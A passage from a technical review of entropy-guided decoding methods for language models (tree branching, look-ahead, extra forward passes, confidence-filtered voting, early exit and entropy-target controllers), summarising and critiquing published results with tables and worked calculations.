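Li and colleagues tried seven entropy thresholds from 0.5 to 4 bits and describe a broad range of them as safe, but for Llama-3.2-1B on MATH-500, all seven scored below both beam search and majority voting. A threshold of 0.5 bits should make the program branch almost as often as beam search, yet the three Qwen models scored 8 to 13 points lower with it than with beam search on MATH-500, and Li and colleagues don't explain why. They describe these as validation results, but nearly all the scores for beam search and voting are identical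 to those in the main results, so the thresholds may have been chosen using the test questions.

Letting the model reason for longer helped more than branching. On the Level II finance exam, Qwen3-8B scored 51.7% with standard decoding and 61.4% with entropy-gated branching. Turning on its thinking mode, which produces much longer reasoning, raised the score to 68.8% without branching. Combining the two gave 73.0%, but took about 280 seconds per question, compared with 60 for branching without thinking. Branching made no difference for Qwen3-1.7B in thinking mode, which scored 54.0% with or without it.

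### Entropy-Tree: more right answers or better doubts?

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Tree*, measured both how often branching finds a right answer and how well the spread of answers indicates an error. Their method branches only where token entropy is at or above the 80th percentile and the most probable token attends strongly to some earlier token, again with a cutoff at the 80th percentile. The attention condition is meant to skip harmless choices such as "the" or "it". It has the same purpose as *TreeAdv*'s list of tokens at which it never branches, but it depends on context. At each fork, the program continues with several of the most probable tokens. Once it has 20 solutions in progress, it stops branching and samples the rest of each one normally.

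The branching probably ends very early. If the entropy and attention conditions were independent, about one token in 25 would meet both. With two branches per fork, four or five successive forks are enough to reach 20 solutions, and that would take roughly 100 tokens. The rest would be ordinary sampling from 20 deliberately different openings.

Wei and colleagues compared the tree with 20 independent samples on seven benchmarks, using Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Pass@20 was higher with the tree in 15 of the 21 comparisons, lower in two and equal in four. The largest gain was on AIME 2025, where the 7B model solved 11 problems at least once with the tree, compared with 7 with independent samples.

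They estimated uncertainty by counting how often each final answer occurred among the 20 solutions and computing the entropy of those frequencies. This measures disagreement between finished solutions rather than uncertainty about the next token. The table gives pass@20 and the AUROC of this estimate for the benchmarks where they report both, with independent samples first and the tree second.

| Model | Benchmark | Pass@20 | AUROC |
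|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | MATH-500 | 80.6%, 83.4% | 0.806, 0.840 |
| 7B | SciBench | 65.8%, 66.6% | 0.787, 0.785 |
| 7B | GPQA-main | 79.5%, 79.9% | 0.586, 0.590 |
| 7B | GPQA-Diamond | 78.8%, 83.8% | 0.621, 0.638 |
| 14B | MATH-500 | 88.4%, 85.6% | 0.859, 0.861 |
| 14B | SciBench | 76.9%, 76.9% | 0.737, 0.751 |
| 14B | GPQA-main | 79.2%, 80.4% | 0.635, 0.622 |
| 14B | GPQA-Diamond | 78.3%, 79.8% | 0.671, 0.696 |
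| 32B | MATH-500 | 82.4%, 84.6% | 0.751, 0.751 |
| 32B | SciBench | 75.1%, 77.5% | 0.765, 0.767 |
| 32B | GPQA-main | 83.3%, 81.9% | 0.672, 0.636 |
| 32B | GPQA-Diamond | 82.8%, 83.8% | 0.649, 0.684 |

On average, the tree raised pass@20 by 1.1 points and AUROC by 0.007, but the two measures didn't always improve together. With the 14B model on GPQA-main, the tree found a right answer more often but was worse at indicating errors. With the same model on MATH-500, it found a right answer less often, and AUROC barely changed.

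Wei and colleagues describe the AUROC results as better calibration, but AUROC measures only how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. A model could rank them perfectly and still assign probabilities that are far too high. Wei and colleagues also don't report majority-vote accuracy, so the experiments don't show whether a user who takes one answer from the tree would be right more often.

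### Branching at random tokens instead

The EAGER and entropy-gated branching papers, like the EDEN experiments, don't include a version with random forks. Hou, Hu and colleagues (2025) include one in *TreeRL*, where they build trees of solutions to train a model. Their method writes several complete solutions, finds the most uncertain tokens in each, and generates new continuations from those points. They call their uncertainty measure entropy, but their formula calculates the surprisal of the token the model chose.

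They tested the search on 500 olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH, using a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B.

| Budget | Method | Solutions | Pass@k | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Independent samples | 16 | 52.4% | 19,858 |
| Small | Random forks | 30 | 54.8% | 24,213 |
| Small | Uncertain forks | 30 | 56.9% | 22,268 |
| Large | Independent samples | 64 | 67.4% | 79,367 |
| Large | Random forks | 136 | 70.0% | 89,452 |
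| Large | Uncertain forks | 136 | 71.0% | 77,768 |

Random forks produced more than half of the improvement over independent samples at both budgets, although they also used more tokens. Trees have an advantage on pass@k wherever they branch, because sharing text lets them produce about twice as many final answers for a similar number of tokens. Branching at uncertain tokens added 2.1 points (about ten problems) over random forks at the small budget and 1.0 point (about five problems) at the large one, and used 8% and 13% fewer tokens. This is modest evidence that uncertainty helps find good places to branch, but it doesn't show whether the additional right answers would win a vote.

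Wei and colleagues also tried branching at random tokens at the same rate and report that it did significantly worse, though they tested this with only one model, Qwen2.5-7B, on MATH-500. Raising the entropy cutoff to the 90th percentile also reduced accuracy, which they attribute to later branching. Accuracy may therefore depend on how early the model branches as well as how uncertain it is at that token.

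Li, Zenn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees*, tested a method that chooses its answer by majority vote. It decodes one solution greedily and notes every other token with a probability above 5%. It then returns to one of those alternatives, continues greedily from there, and repeats the process. They compared several ways of choosing the next alternative, using Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K. The scores are for maj@8.

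| Alternative to explore next | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The earliest in the text | 45.1% |
| The one whose text so far is most probable | 43.3% |
| A random one, weighted by the probability of its text so far | 42.7% |
| The one with the highest probability at its own position | 35.3% |
| The latest in the text | 34.1% |

The fourth rule is the closest to an entropy trigger, because an alternative token has the highest probability where the model is almost evenly split between two tokens. It was nearly ten points worse than taking the earliest alternative. The study also tested weighting each solution by its probability, which might correct the distortion caused by counting branches equally in a vote. With the second rule and a small change that abandons repetitive branches, weighting lowered the 0.5B model's accuracy from 44.1% to 41.8%. It made almost no difference for a 7B model.

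Branching at the most uncertain tokens can also cluster the forks together. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026), which uses trees in training, found that the four highest-entropy tokens often lay within one narrow part of a solution. Requiring a minimum distance between forks improved the results, which suggests that clustering limits them, but measuring entropy over whole sentences worked better still.

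Fork-Think, the method in *Fork-Think with Confidence*, avoids clustering by forking only once. It decodes up to 2,048 tokens greedily, selects one of them, samples 32 continuations from that point and takes the majority answer. In nine comparisons with 32 independent samples, Fork-Think was better in five, worse in three and equal in one, and it used 3% to 30% fewer tokens.

However, its formula seems to select tokens where the model is confident instead of uncertain ones. It averages the log-probabilities of the ten most probable tokens and branches where the average is lowest. If one token has a probability of 0.99 and nine others share the remaining 0.01 equally, the average is −6.1. If all ten are equally likely, the average is higher, at −2.3. The formula therefore causes branching where the model is most certain, which may be why the forks were mostly digits, variables and operators.

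The paper also tested the reverse rule and a rule that branches at the token with the highest entropy. The table averages the results over three models and two years of AIME.

| Fork | Majority-vote accuracy | Tokens, relative to independent samples |
|---|---|---|
| None (32 independent samples) | 77.6% | 100% |
| Lowest average log-probability | 78.3% | 83% |
| Highest average log-probability | 76.0% | 92% |
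| Highest entropy | 77.5% | 94% |

Branching at the most uncertain token was no more accurate than branching at what appears to be a very certain one, and it saved fewer tokens.

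## Adding reasoning or stopping it when entropy changes

A program can also use entropy to decide how much work the model does before it answers. When entropy is high, the program can look a few words ahead, run the model a second time or ask for written reasoning. It can also end a solution early. Schemes that add computation at uncertain steps need to be compared with adding it at every step. Stopping early mostly saves tokens, which is useful but doesn't make answers more correct.

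### Looking ahead to the next punctuation mark

*Cautious Next Token Prediction* tries out several continuations at uncertain steps. At each token, the program

1. computes the entropy H of the next-token distribution;
2. sets the number of trials to N = ⌊N_max × (H − H_min)/(H_max − H_min)⌋, but never below 1 or above N_max;
3. samples a single token as usual if N is 1;
4. otherwise samples N separate continuations, each up to the next punctuation mark or line break;
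5. keeps the continuation with the lowest perplexity and goes on from there.

Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal per token, so the program keeps the continuation with the highest probability after adjusting for length. The experiments used N_max = 10, H_min = 0.01 and H_max = 1.5. If entropy is in nats, the program draws two trials once entropy reaches 0.31 nats, four when the probability is split evenly between two tokens, and ten once entropy reaches 1.5 nats. EDEN needs at least 3.53 nats to open a second branch.

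Choosing by perplexity removes much of the variety that the trials add. The Australian example has an entropy of 1.00 nats, so it gets six trials. At a temperature of 1, there is a 99.8% chance that at least one names Sydney. If the trials differ only in the city, the program then keeps Sydney, whereas ordinary sampling would pick Canberra 23% of the time. The paper proves that its method beats a single sample, but the proof assumes that a correct continuation always has lower perplexity than the incorrect ones.

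The table shows accuracy in percent. StrategyQA is a set of commonsense questions.

| Model | Benchmark | Greedy | Sampling | Cautious | Tokens, relative to sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 79.8 | 79.4 | 81.6 | 3.1× |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | 41.5 | 41.5 | 47.1 | 3.0× |
| Llama-3.1-8B | StrategyQA | 72.9 | 72.0 | 73.2 | 5.8× |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | GSM8K | 64.6 | 61.6 | 65.7 | 2.9× |
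| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | MATH | 32.5 | 27.9 | 37.7 | 3.0× |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | StrategyQA | 53.6 | 51.7 | 53.0 | 5.7× |

The gains are clearest on MATH, where Llama solved about 11 more of the 200 problems. But three ordinary solutions use about as many tokens as one cautious solution, and the paper doesn't report results for a majority vote among three. Beam search with five texts was slightly more accurate than the cautious method for Llama on GSM8K (82.3%) and MATH (48.0%), though it used about 60% to 70% more tokens.

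The distilled model's scores look too low to reflect its reasoning ability. It used about 940 tokens per MATH problem with greedy decoding, while *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* reports an average of 5,736 tokens and a score of 83.5% on MATH-500 for what appears to be the same model. Letting the model reason at its normal length would probably help far more than looking ahead.

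Adding a vote among 40 solutions gave mixed results. For Llama, cautious solutions raised the vote's accuracy from 84.8% to 85.2% on GSM8K and from 56.0% to 57.5% on MATH, again with three times the tokens. For the distilled model, accuracy rose from 29.5% to 41.0% on MATH but fell from 78.3% to 71.7% on GSM8K. It may have fallen because selecting by perplexity makes the solutions more alike, so they share the same mistakes.

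Entropy contributes little to the gains on reasoning tasks. On GSM8K with Llama, the full method scored 81.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.6. A version that always drew six trials scored 81.1%, and one that drew more trials when entropy was low scored 81.2%. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, both variants scored 3.8%, compared with 74.0% for the full method, because their output tended to be repetitive. Limiting the look-ahead to uncertain steps seems to matter more for open-ended text than for arithmetic.

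The paper also reports results for choosing the complete solution with the lowest perplexity from several candidates. On GSM8K, accuracy was 79.5% with five candidates and 76.1% with 40, both below greedy decoding's 79.8%. Having more candidates made it more likely that one was wrong but had low perplexity.

### Running the model a second time

*HARP* (Storaï and Hwang, 2024) adds computation without adding text. When entropy exceeds 1 bit (0.69 nats), it sets a random 20% of the numbers that represent the input tokens to zero and runs the model again. It then averages the raw scores from the two passes and chooses a token as usual. This can change which token ranks first, unlike drawing again from the same distribution.

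They also tested a second pass at every token. The table shows percent accuracy with greedy decoding. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a passage, and the other two new benchmarks are multiple-choice tests.

| Model | Benchmark | No second pass | At uncertain tokens | At every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | CommonsenseQA | 78.8 | 80.3 | 77.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 76.9 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
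| Llama 3.1 8B | LAMBADA | 30.9 | 36.0 | 36.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU-Pro | 46.4 | 48.2 | 44.9 |
| Mistral 7B | CommonsenseQA | 70.4 | 71.0 | 70.4 |
| Mistral 7B | GSM8K | 43.6 | 48.4 | 45.7 |
| Mistral 7B | LAMBADA | 45.2 | 49.8 | 49.6 |
| Mistral 7B | MMLU-Pro | 31.8 | 31.8 | 31.8 |

Choosing the tokens by entropy did better than always adding the pass in five cases, equally well in two and negligibly worse in one. Most of the branching papers lack this kind of control. The differences amount to a few problems, however, because Storaï and Hwang used only part of each benchmark. Llama's GSM8K scores are consistent with a set of 199 problems, in which case its gain of 1.5 points is three problems.

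More passes usually didn't help. Allowing up to four extra passes while entropy stayed high raised Llama's GSM8K score to 80.4% but lowered its MMLU-Pro score to 43.7%. Each extra pass adds random damage to the input and gives the undamaged version less weight in the average.

Generation took 16% to 26% longer with greedy decoding, but Storaï and Hwang measured this with caching turned off. Programs normally cache their results for earlier tokens and process only the newest token. The second pass can't reuse those results because it changes the earlier tokens too, so the relative slowdown would be larger in ordinary use.

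### Reasoning before an uncertain line of code

*Uncertainty-Guided Chain-of-Thought for Code Generation with LLMs* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that adds written reasoning, or chain of thought, when the model is uncertain about the next line of a program. The method measures uncertainty at the first token of each new line, after any indentation. If uncertainty is below a threshold, the model writes the line with greedy decoding. If it is above the threshold, the model writes five versions, each with a comment explaining the next step followed by the code. The method keeps the version with the largest average gap between the probabilities of the top two tokens.

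The table gives the percentage of DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B's programs that passed all tests. MHPP is a set of 210 harder Python problems.

| Method | HumanEval | MHPP |
|---|---|---|
| Code directly | 48.1 | 23.3 or 24.7 |
| Reason before every program | 40.8 | 16.2 |
| Plan before every program, following examples | 54.2 | 19.0 |
| Reason at uncertain lines, one version | 53.0 | 22.9 |
| Reason at uncertain lines, best of five | 55.5 | 26.2 |

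Two tables in the paper give different MHPP scores for direct coding. The headline gain of 6.1% is the relative increase from 24.7% to 26.2%, or three more problems solved. With only one version per uncertain line, reasoning did no better than direct coding on MHPP, so the gain depends on having five versions to choose from. The experiments didn't test choosing among five versions of the line written without reasoning.

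Selective reasoning did better here than reasoning every time, although planning before every program came within two problems of it on HumanEval. When Zhu and colleagues lowered the threshold until most lines triggered reasoning, accuracy fell below that of direct coding. They tested base models without training in long reasoning, so the result may not hold for current reasoning models. The gains from selective reasoning were already small for the strongest of the three models, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, which solved one more problem on HumanEval and two more on MHPP.

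The threshold applies to entropy divided by its maximum, and values from 0.2 to 0.3 worked best. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, this range is about 2.1 to 3.1 nats, so an even choice between two tokens would never trigger reasoning. An alternative measure, one minus the gap between the top two probabilities, gives such a choice the highest possible value. This measure performed about as well, with 56.1% on HumanEval and 25.7% on MHPP.

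### When high entropy is a reason not to think

Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Should LLMs Reason?*, reach nearly the opposite rule. They found that reasoning tended to help most on tasks where entropy fell over the first 64 tokens, and less where it rose or fluctuated. Their program generates those tokens with an ordinary prompt and computes the total entropy S, the rank correlation r between entropy and position, and a measure a of how jagged the sequence is. It then chooses

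- step-by-step reasoning if r < −k·a;
- a direct answer if r > k·a, or if r is positive and S exceeds a threshold;
- the ordinary prompt otherwise.

Here k is a constant. A model with high and rising entropy therefore does less reasoning. This makes sense if the model is uncertain because it lacks a fact, since reasoning can't supply the fact. The two previous schemes react to single tokens, so this one doesn't directly contradict them, but it casts doubt on the assumption that an uncertain model should always think for longer.

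Across 15 benchmarks and seven models, the method used 16% to 55% fewer tokens than always reasoning, at comparable accuracy. Xia and colleagues also report accuracy gains of up to 4.9 points, but for a version that generates a second, direct answer and uses the answer key to choose between the two.

### Discarding uncertain solutions before a vote

*Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses certainty to decide which solutions to include in a majority vote. Its method, DeepConf, defines a token's confidence as the average surprisal of the k most probable tokens, which is high when most of the alternatives are improbable.

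This is Fork-Think's average with the sign reversed, and it can be higher even when entropy is also higher. With k = 10, two tokens with almost equal probabilities and eight others sharing 0.001 give a confidence of 7.3, compared with 6.1 for the earlier example with one token at 0.99, although the next token is far less certain. DeepConf averages the measure over 2,048 tokens, so it detects long uncertain passages rather than single forks.

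For each problem, the version that works during generation

1. writes 16 complete solutions and records the confidence of the least confident 2,048-token window in each;
2. sets a threshold that the top 10% of these solutions would pass (the strict setting) or the top 90% (the lenient one);
3. writes more solutions, ending any whose latest window falls below the threshold;
4. takes a vote among the remaining solutions, weighted by confidence;
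5. stops when one answer has at least 95% of the weight, or after 512 solutions.

The table compares an ordinary vote among 512 solutions to the strict setting. Each cell gives the two accuracies in percent, then the reduction in tokens. BRUMO is a mathematics olympiad at Brown University, and HMMT is the Harvard-MIT tournament.

| Contest | DeepSeek 8B | Qwen3 32B | gpt-oss 120B |
|---|---|---|---|
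| AIME 2024 | 86.7, 92.5 (−78%) | 84.8, 89.5 (−67%) | 96.7, 97.0 (−80%) |
| AIME 2025 | 82.3, 86.4 (−69%) | 80.1, 80.2 (−53%) | 97.1, 97.9 (−85%) |
| BRUMO 2025 | 93.3, 93.3 (−70%) | 93.3, 92.4 (−56%) | 83.8, 83.4 (−73%) |
| HMMT 2025 | 69.8, 77.6 (−64%) | 63.4, 64.5 (−44%) | 92.8, 92.0 (−76%) |

DeepConf saved tokens in every case, but most of the large gains in accuracy were for DeepSeek 8B. The lenient setting used 19% to 59% fewer tokens and changed accuracy by between −0.9 and +1.6 points, so it mainly saves computation. The strict setting also makes some models more accurate.

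Some of the saving comes from stopping early rather than from discarding uncertain solutions. DeepConf stops at 95% agreement, while the ordinary vote uses all 512 solutions even if the first 50 agree. An ordinary vote with the same stopping rule would be a fairer baseline. The rise in accuracy does seem to come from discarding solutions, because weighting votes by average confidence changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points when no solutions were discarded.

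Confidence is less reliable for choosing a single solution. Zhao and colleagues tested one of DeepConf's measures, the average confidence near the end of a solution, on five models and six benchmarks. Choosing the solution with the highest value did worse than the average single solution in 17 of the 30 combinations of model and benchmark, including all five models on a benchmark of tasks that require planning and tool use.

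They argue that the timing of uncertainty matters, because early uncertainty can be useful exploration. Among 64 solutions to one question, uncertainty was centred 47% of the way through the typical correct solution and 55% through the typical incorrect one. A rule that discards a solution at its first uncertain passage could therefore lose some correct ones.

### Stopping when the answer settles

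Reasoning models often continue long after they could give the right answer. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning*, whose main method works during training, tested this by cutting finished MATH-500 solutions short at high-entropy transition points. Removing the last segment eliminated 26.8% of the reasoning tokens and lowered accuracy from 92.8% to 92.6%. Removing the last four eliminated 67.4% but lowered accuracy by 8.6 points. Finding these cuts requires the complete solution, so the test shows how much text was unnecessary but not how to stop in time.

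Wang, McInerney and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy After ‹/Think› for reasoning model early exiting*, propose a rule that works during generation. Their method, EAT, tests what would happen if the reasoning ended now. After each paragraph, the program temporarily adds the marker that ends the thinking section, usually followed by "Final answer:", and computes the entropy E of the next token. It then updates a running mean M and variance V:

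M ← (1 − α)M + αE, V ← (1 − α)V + α(E − M)².

After correcting for the starting values, the method ends the reasoning if V is below a threshold δ. Otherwise it removes the added text and lets the model continue. An α of about 0.2 worked well, and each check takes about as long as generating one token.

The rule responds to stable entropy, whether high or low. With α = 0.2, V can fall by only about 20% per paragraph once the reasoning is well under way. Falling from 0.1 to 0.001 therefore takes at least 20 paragraphs, so the model has some time to change its answer after entropy settles.

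How well entropy tracks accuracy depends heavily on where the program measures it. Wang and colleagues found that entropy inside the reasoning, measured after each line break, was noisy and had no clear relation to accuracy. Entropy after the end marker tended to settle when accuracy stopped improving. Even after the end marker, entropy at the first token can miss uncertainty about later tokens. If a tokenizer splits numbers into digits, a model that gives 204 and 209 similar probabilities could have almost no entropy at the first digit. Wang and colleagues expect the signal to be weaker for long outputs such as code.

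On MATH-500 and AIME 2025, EAT used 12% to 22% fewer tokens than a fixed token limit per question at the same accuracy. The researchers generated one long solution per question and worked out afterwards where the rule would have stopped it. A confidence score computed from a five-token trial answer performed about as well on MATH-500, but took about five times as much computation as entropy did.

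EAT can also work without the reasoning model's probabilities, because a second model can read the text and compute the entropy. A 1.5B model did this for a 70B Llama model, and a 4B model did it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on eight AIME questions. This makes EAT usable with the many vendors' interfaces that don't provide probabilities, but only if the vendor shows the full reasoning as it is produced.

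### Settling on the wrong answer

In *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) consistently observed that entropy stayed high, dropped sharply and then stayed low. The drop suggests that the model has settled on an answer, but it doesn't show whether the answer is right, so a stopping rule based on the drop can end the reasoning at a wrong answer. Stopping there saves tokens either way, but it removes the chance to correct a mistake.

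The tests of EAT on GPQA-Diamond show how the choice of questions can hide this problem. The main results include only questions that the model answered correctly at least 80% of the time by the end of its reasoning. On the full set, EAT was no more efficient than a fixed limit. On many questions that the model couldn't solve, entropy never settled, so the program used its entire token budget. On others, accuracy started relatively high and declined as the model continued, and entropy either didn't settle or settled only after the best stopping point.

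Discarding solutions by confidence can turn a correct majority into a wrong one. Suppose 60 of 100 solutions give the right answer, but six of the ten most confident give the same wrong answer. A vote among only those ten would pick the wrong answer. Fu and colleagues measured such losses with gpt-oss 120B when they kept only the most confident tenth of 512 complete solutions. Ranking solutions by the confidence of their last 2,048 tokens lowered accuracy on HMMT 2025 from 92.9% to 88.9%, and ranking them by their least confident passages lowered accuracy on BRUMO 2025 from 86.7% to 82.9%.

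The same model produced the paper's headline result, a rise from 97.0% to 99.9% on AIME 2025. Each contest has about 30 problems, so the gain and the losses each amount to about one problem. Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to the model being overconfident on problems it gets wrong, and recommend the lenient setting as safer. That setting keeps more of the less confident solutions, and the right answer may be among them.

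## What happens when low entropy becomes the goal

Most of the schemes described so far use entropy as a trigger, which can fail by firing in the wrong places. A program can also treat entropy as a target, adjusting the sampling until the measured entropy matches a chosen value. This can fail even when the program reaches the target, because entropy can fall without any answer becoming more correct. EDT is between the two approaches, since it lowers the temperature at confident steps but doesn't aim for a particular entropy.

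### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that any statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In decoding, the regularity is that wrong solutions tend to have higher entropy than right ones, and the pressure is a rule that pushes entropy down.

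Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, three of which apply to decoding:

- Regressional: choosing by an imperfect measure also selects for the measure's errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. If the goal and the error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, a candidate two units above average on the measure is on average only one unit above on the goal.
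- Extremal: strong pressure leads to cases where the old relationship no longer holds. Moderately low entropy is more common in right solutions, but extremely low entropy is typical of a model stuck repeating a phrase.
- Causal: someone changes the measure directly and leaves the goal as it was, like a teacher who alters grades. Temperature allows this in decoding, because it changes entropy without adding any knowledge.

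The remaining mechanism, adversarial, needs a second agent with its own aims, which ordinary decoding doesn't have.

Even a prompt can directly change a model's entropy. *Language Models Can Coarsely Modulate Entropy Under Instruction* describes asking open-source models to be more or less certain when choosing between two options. Several models shifted their entropy in the requested direction, even though neither option was correct.

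El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish two forms of Goodhart's law in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. In the weak form, optimizing the measure further is useless for the goal, and in the strong form it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by an extreme amount. In *Cautious Next Token Prediction*, choosing the solution with the lowest perplexity became less accurate as the number of candidates grew, which looks like the strong form.

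### Cooling without learning

Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, and exactly one of them is right. The table shows the effect of lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5.

| | T = 1 | T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the top token | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Entropy | 0.67 nats | 0.62 nats |
| Sampled accuracy if the top token is right 60% of the time | 0.52 | 0.54 |
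| Sampled accuracy if the top token is right 40% of the time | 0.48 | 0.46 |

As in the Australian example, cooling doesn't change the ranking of the tokens or add any information to the model. In the 60% case, cooling raises sampled accuracy but makes calibration worse, because the model now gives a probability of 0.69 to a token that is right 60% of the time.

For any number of tokens, let zᵢ be the raw score of token i, and let cᵢ be the chance that the final answer is right if the solution continues with that token. The sampled accuracy at this step is then A = Σ pᵢcᵢ. With β = 1/T, a small increase in β (slight cooling) changes entropy and accuracy at the rates

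dH/dβ = −β · Var(z), dA/dβ = Cov(z, c),

where the program's current probabilities weight both the variance and the covariance. Entropy falls whenever the candidates' scores differ. Accuracy rises only if tokens with higher scores are more often right.

At a temperature of 1, Var(z) equals the varentropy, so varentropy indicates how strongly entropy responds to temperature. When two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, varentropy is zero, so the entropy stays at 0.69 nats whatever the temperature.

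### One target for every token

Entropy varies widely within a normal solution, so a program that held it at 0.3 nats for every token would have to lower the temperature at some steps and raise it at others.

| Probabilities at T = 1 | Entropy at T = 1 | Temperature needed for 0.3 nats | Top token's new probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.06 | 1.98 | 0.91 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.91 |
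| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 | None | 0.50 |

The first two steps end up with the same distribution, although the model was almost certain at one and close to undecided at the other. At the confident step, the chance of drawing the second token rises from 1% to 9%. Over ten such steps, the chance of drawing it at least once rises from 10% to 61%. Entropy also stops being useful as a warning, because it is the same at both steps. A designer who combines a controller with a trigger should therefore compute the trigger's entropy from the original scores.

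Real controllers adjust the temperature more gradually, using the errors at earlier tokens to set it for the next one. After a long run of confident tokens, such as a copied equation, a controller with an entropy target of 0.3 will have raised the temperature for the tokens that follow.

*Entropic-Time Inference* includes a controller of this type. With H* as the target and η as a constant that sets the strength of the response, it updates the temperature by

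T ← T × exp(η(H − H*)),

within fixed limits. The printed rule has the wrong sign, since entropy above the target raises the temperature and so tends to raise entropy further. Anyone who copies it should swap H and H*. When this temperature control ran without the system's other components, the variance of entropy fell by 15% to 20% and output quality did not change.

The same paper measures a model's progress by adding up every fall in entropy and ignoring every rise. A text whose entropy alternates between 0.1 and 1 nat would gain 0.9 nats of progress every two tokens. The temperature control increased this measure of progress per unit of computation by 8%, again with no change in quality.

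### A feedback controller tested on mathematics

In 2026 a developer tested a feedback controller on 200 MATH problems, using a 4-bit version of Qwen3.5-2B with a limit of 4,096 tokens per problem. At each step the controller computes entropy over the highest-scoring tokens. It then adjusts the temperature and the min-p fraction based on the gap between that entropy and a target, the accumulated gap, the gap's rate of change and, in some versions, its acceleration. On the project's funding page, *cybernetic entropy controller*, the developer calls the acceleration term the key contribution.

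Without the controller, at a temperature of 0.7 and a min-p of 0.05, the model solved 120 problems (60%). The table shows accuracy for the nine controlled runs.

| Settings adjusted | Target entropy | No acceleration term | With the term | With the term doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature and min-p | 0.3 | 54.5% | 52.0% | 50.0% |
| Temperature and min-p | 0.1 | 57.5% | 54.5% | 58.0% |
| Min-p only | 0.1 | 60.5% | 63.5% | 53.0% |

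The three runs with a target entropy of 0.3 hit it on average and were the least accurate of the runs with temperature control. The best run had a target of 0.1 but also averaged 0.3, the largest miss of any run, so average entropy can't explain why it did better than those three. The developer didn't record the baseline's entropy, so it's unclear whether the controller lowered or raised entropy.

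The developer reports a gain of 3%, which is the difference between 63.5% and 60%. The standard error of the baseline's accuracy is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) = 0.035,

or 3.5 points, as large as the gain itself. The difference between two such runs has a standard error of about 4.9 points, so the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from −6 to +13 points.

Comparing the runs problem by problem could give a narrower interval if they all used the same 200 problems. The best run solved seven more problems than the baseline. That difference would be significant at the 5% level only if the two runs had different results on at most nine problems, and so few differences are unlikely for a small model sampling at a temperature of 0.7.

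Reporting the best of nine runs weakens the evidence further. If the controller had no effect and every run had a true accuracy of 60%, the best of nine independent runs would score about 65% on average, and at least one would reach 63.5% about 82% of the time. Seven of the nine runs scored below the baseline, and the average was 55.9%. The acceleration term doesn't have a consistent effect. Accuracy fell as the term grew in the first row, and it fell by 10.5 points when the term doubled in the last row.

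The evidence of harm from the 0.3 target is a little stronger. The three runs with that target together solved 52.2% of the problems, 7.8 points below the baseline. This gap is just under two standard errors if we treat the runs as independent, but it depends on a single baseline run.

The developer describes the results as preliminary and recommends dropping temperature control, because temperature changes the entropy the program is meant to control. A planned version would take its target from a smaller model's entropy, so that different kinds of text, such as poetry and code, could have different targets. But a smaller model often has high entropy at steps where the larger one is confident and correct, and copying that entropy could add randomness there.

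### Minimising entropy during generation

Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, report gains from lowering entropy. Their inference-time method, EM-INF, leaves the model unchanged and treats the raw scores at each step as numbers it can adjust. The program

1. computes the probabilities pᵢ and the entropy H;
2. changes each score to zᵢ + η·pᵢ(log pᵢ + H), which is one step of gradient descent on entropy;
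3. repeats this for 5 to 15 steps, but stops lowering entropy at a floor between 0.1 and 0.5;
4. samples a token from the new distribution.

A token's score rises if its surprisal is below the entropy and falls if its surprisal is above the entropy. In the Australian example, one step with η = 1 raises Sydney's score from 3 to 3.35 and lowers Canberra's from 2 to 1.89. The probability of Sydney, the wrong answer, rises from 64% to 73%.

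Agarwal and colleagues prove that EM-INF never changes which token is most probable, so it would make no difference to greedy decoding. It can reorder the other tokens, because the size of each adjustment depends on the token's probability. They compared it with a simpler method, adaptive temperature, which lowers the temperature at each step until entropy is about half its original value or reaches a floor. The table shows accuracy in percent, with mathematics averaged over five benchmarks.

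| Model | Task | Sampling, T = 0.1 | Greedy | Adaptive temperature | EM-INF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics | 44.2 | 45.1 | 45.3 | 46.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LeetCode | 0.6 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Physics | 18.6 | 18.8 | 23.7 | 23.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 40.5 | 40.8 | 43.3 | 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LeetCode | 47.2 | 46.1 | 49.4 | 51.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Physics | 23.4 | 23.7 | 25.8 | 26.9 |
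| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | 19.6 | 19.6 | 23.1 | 21.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LeetCode | 10.6 | 12.8 | 17.2 | 14.4 |
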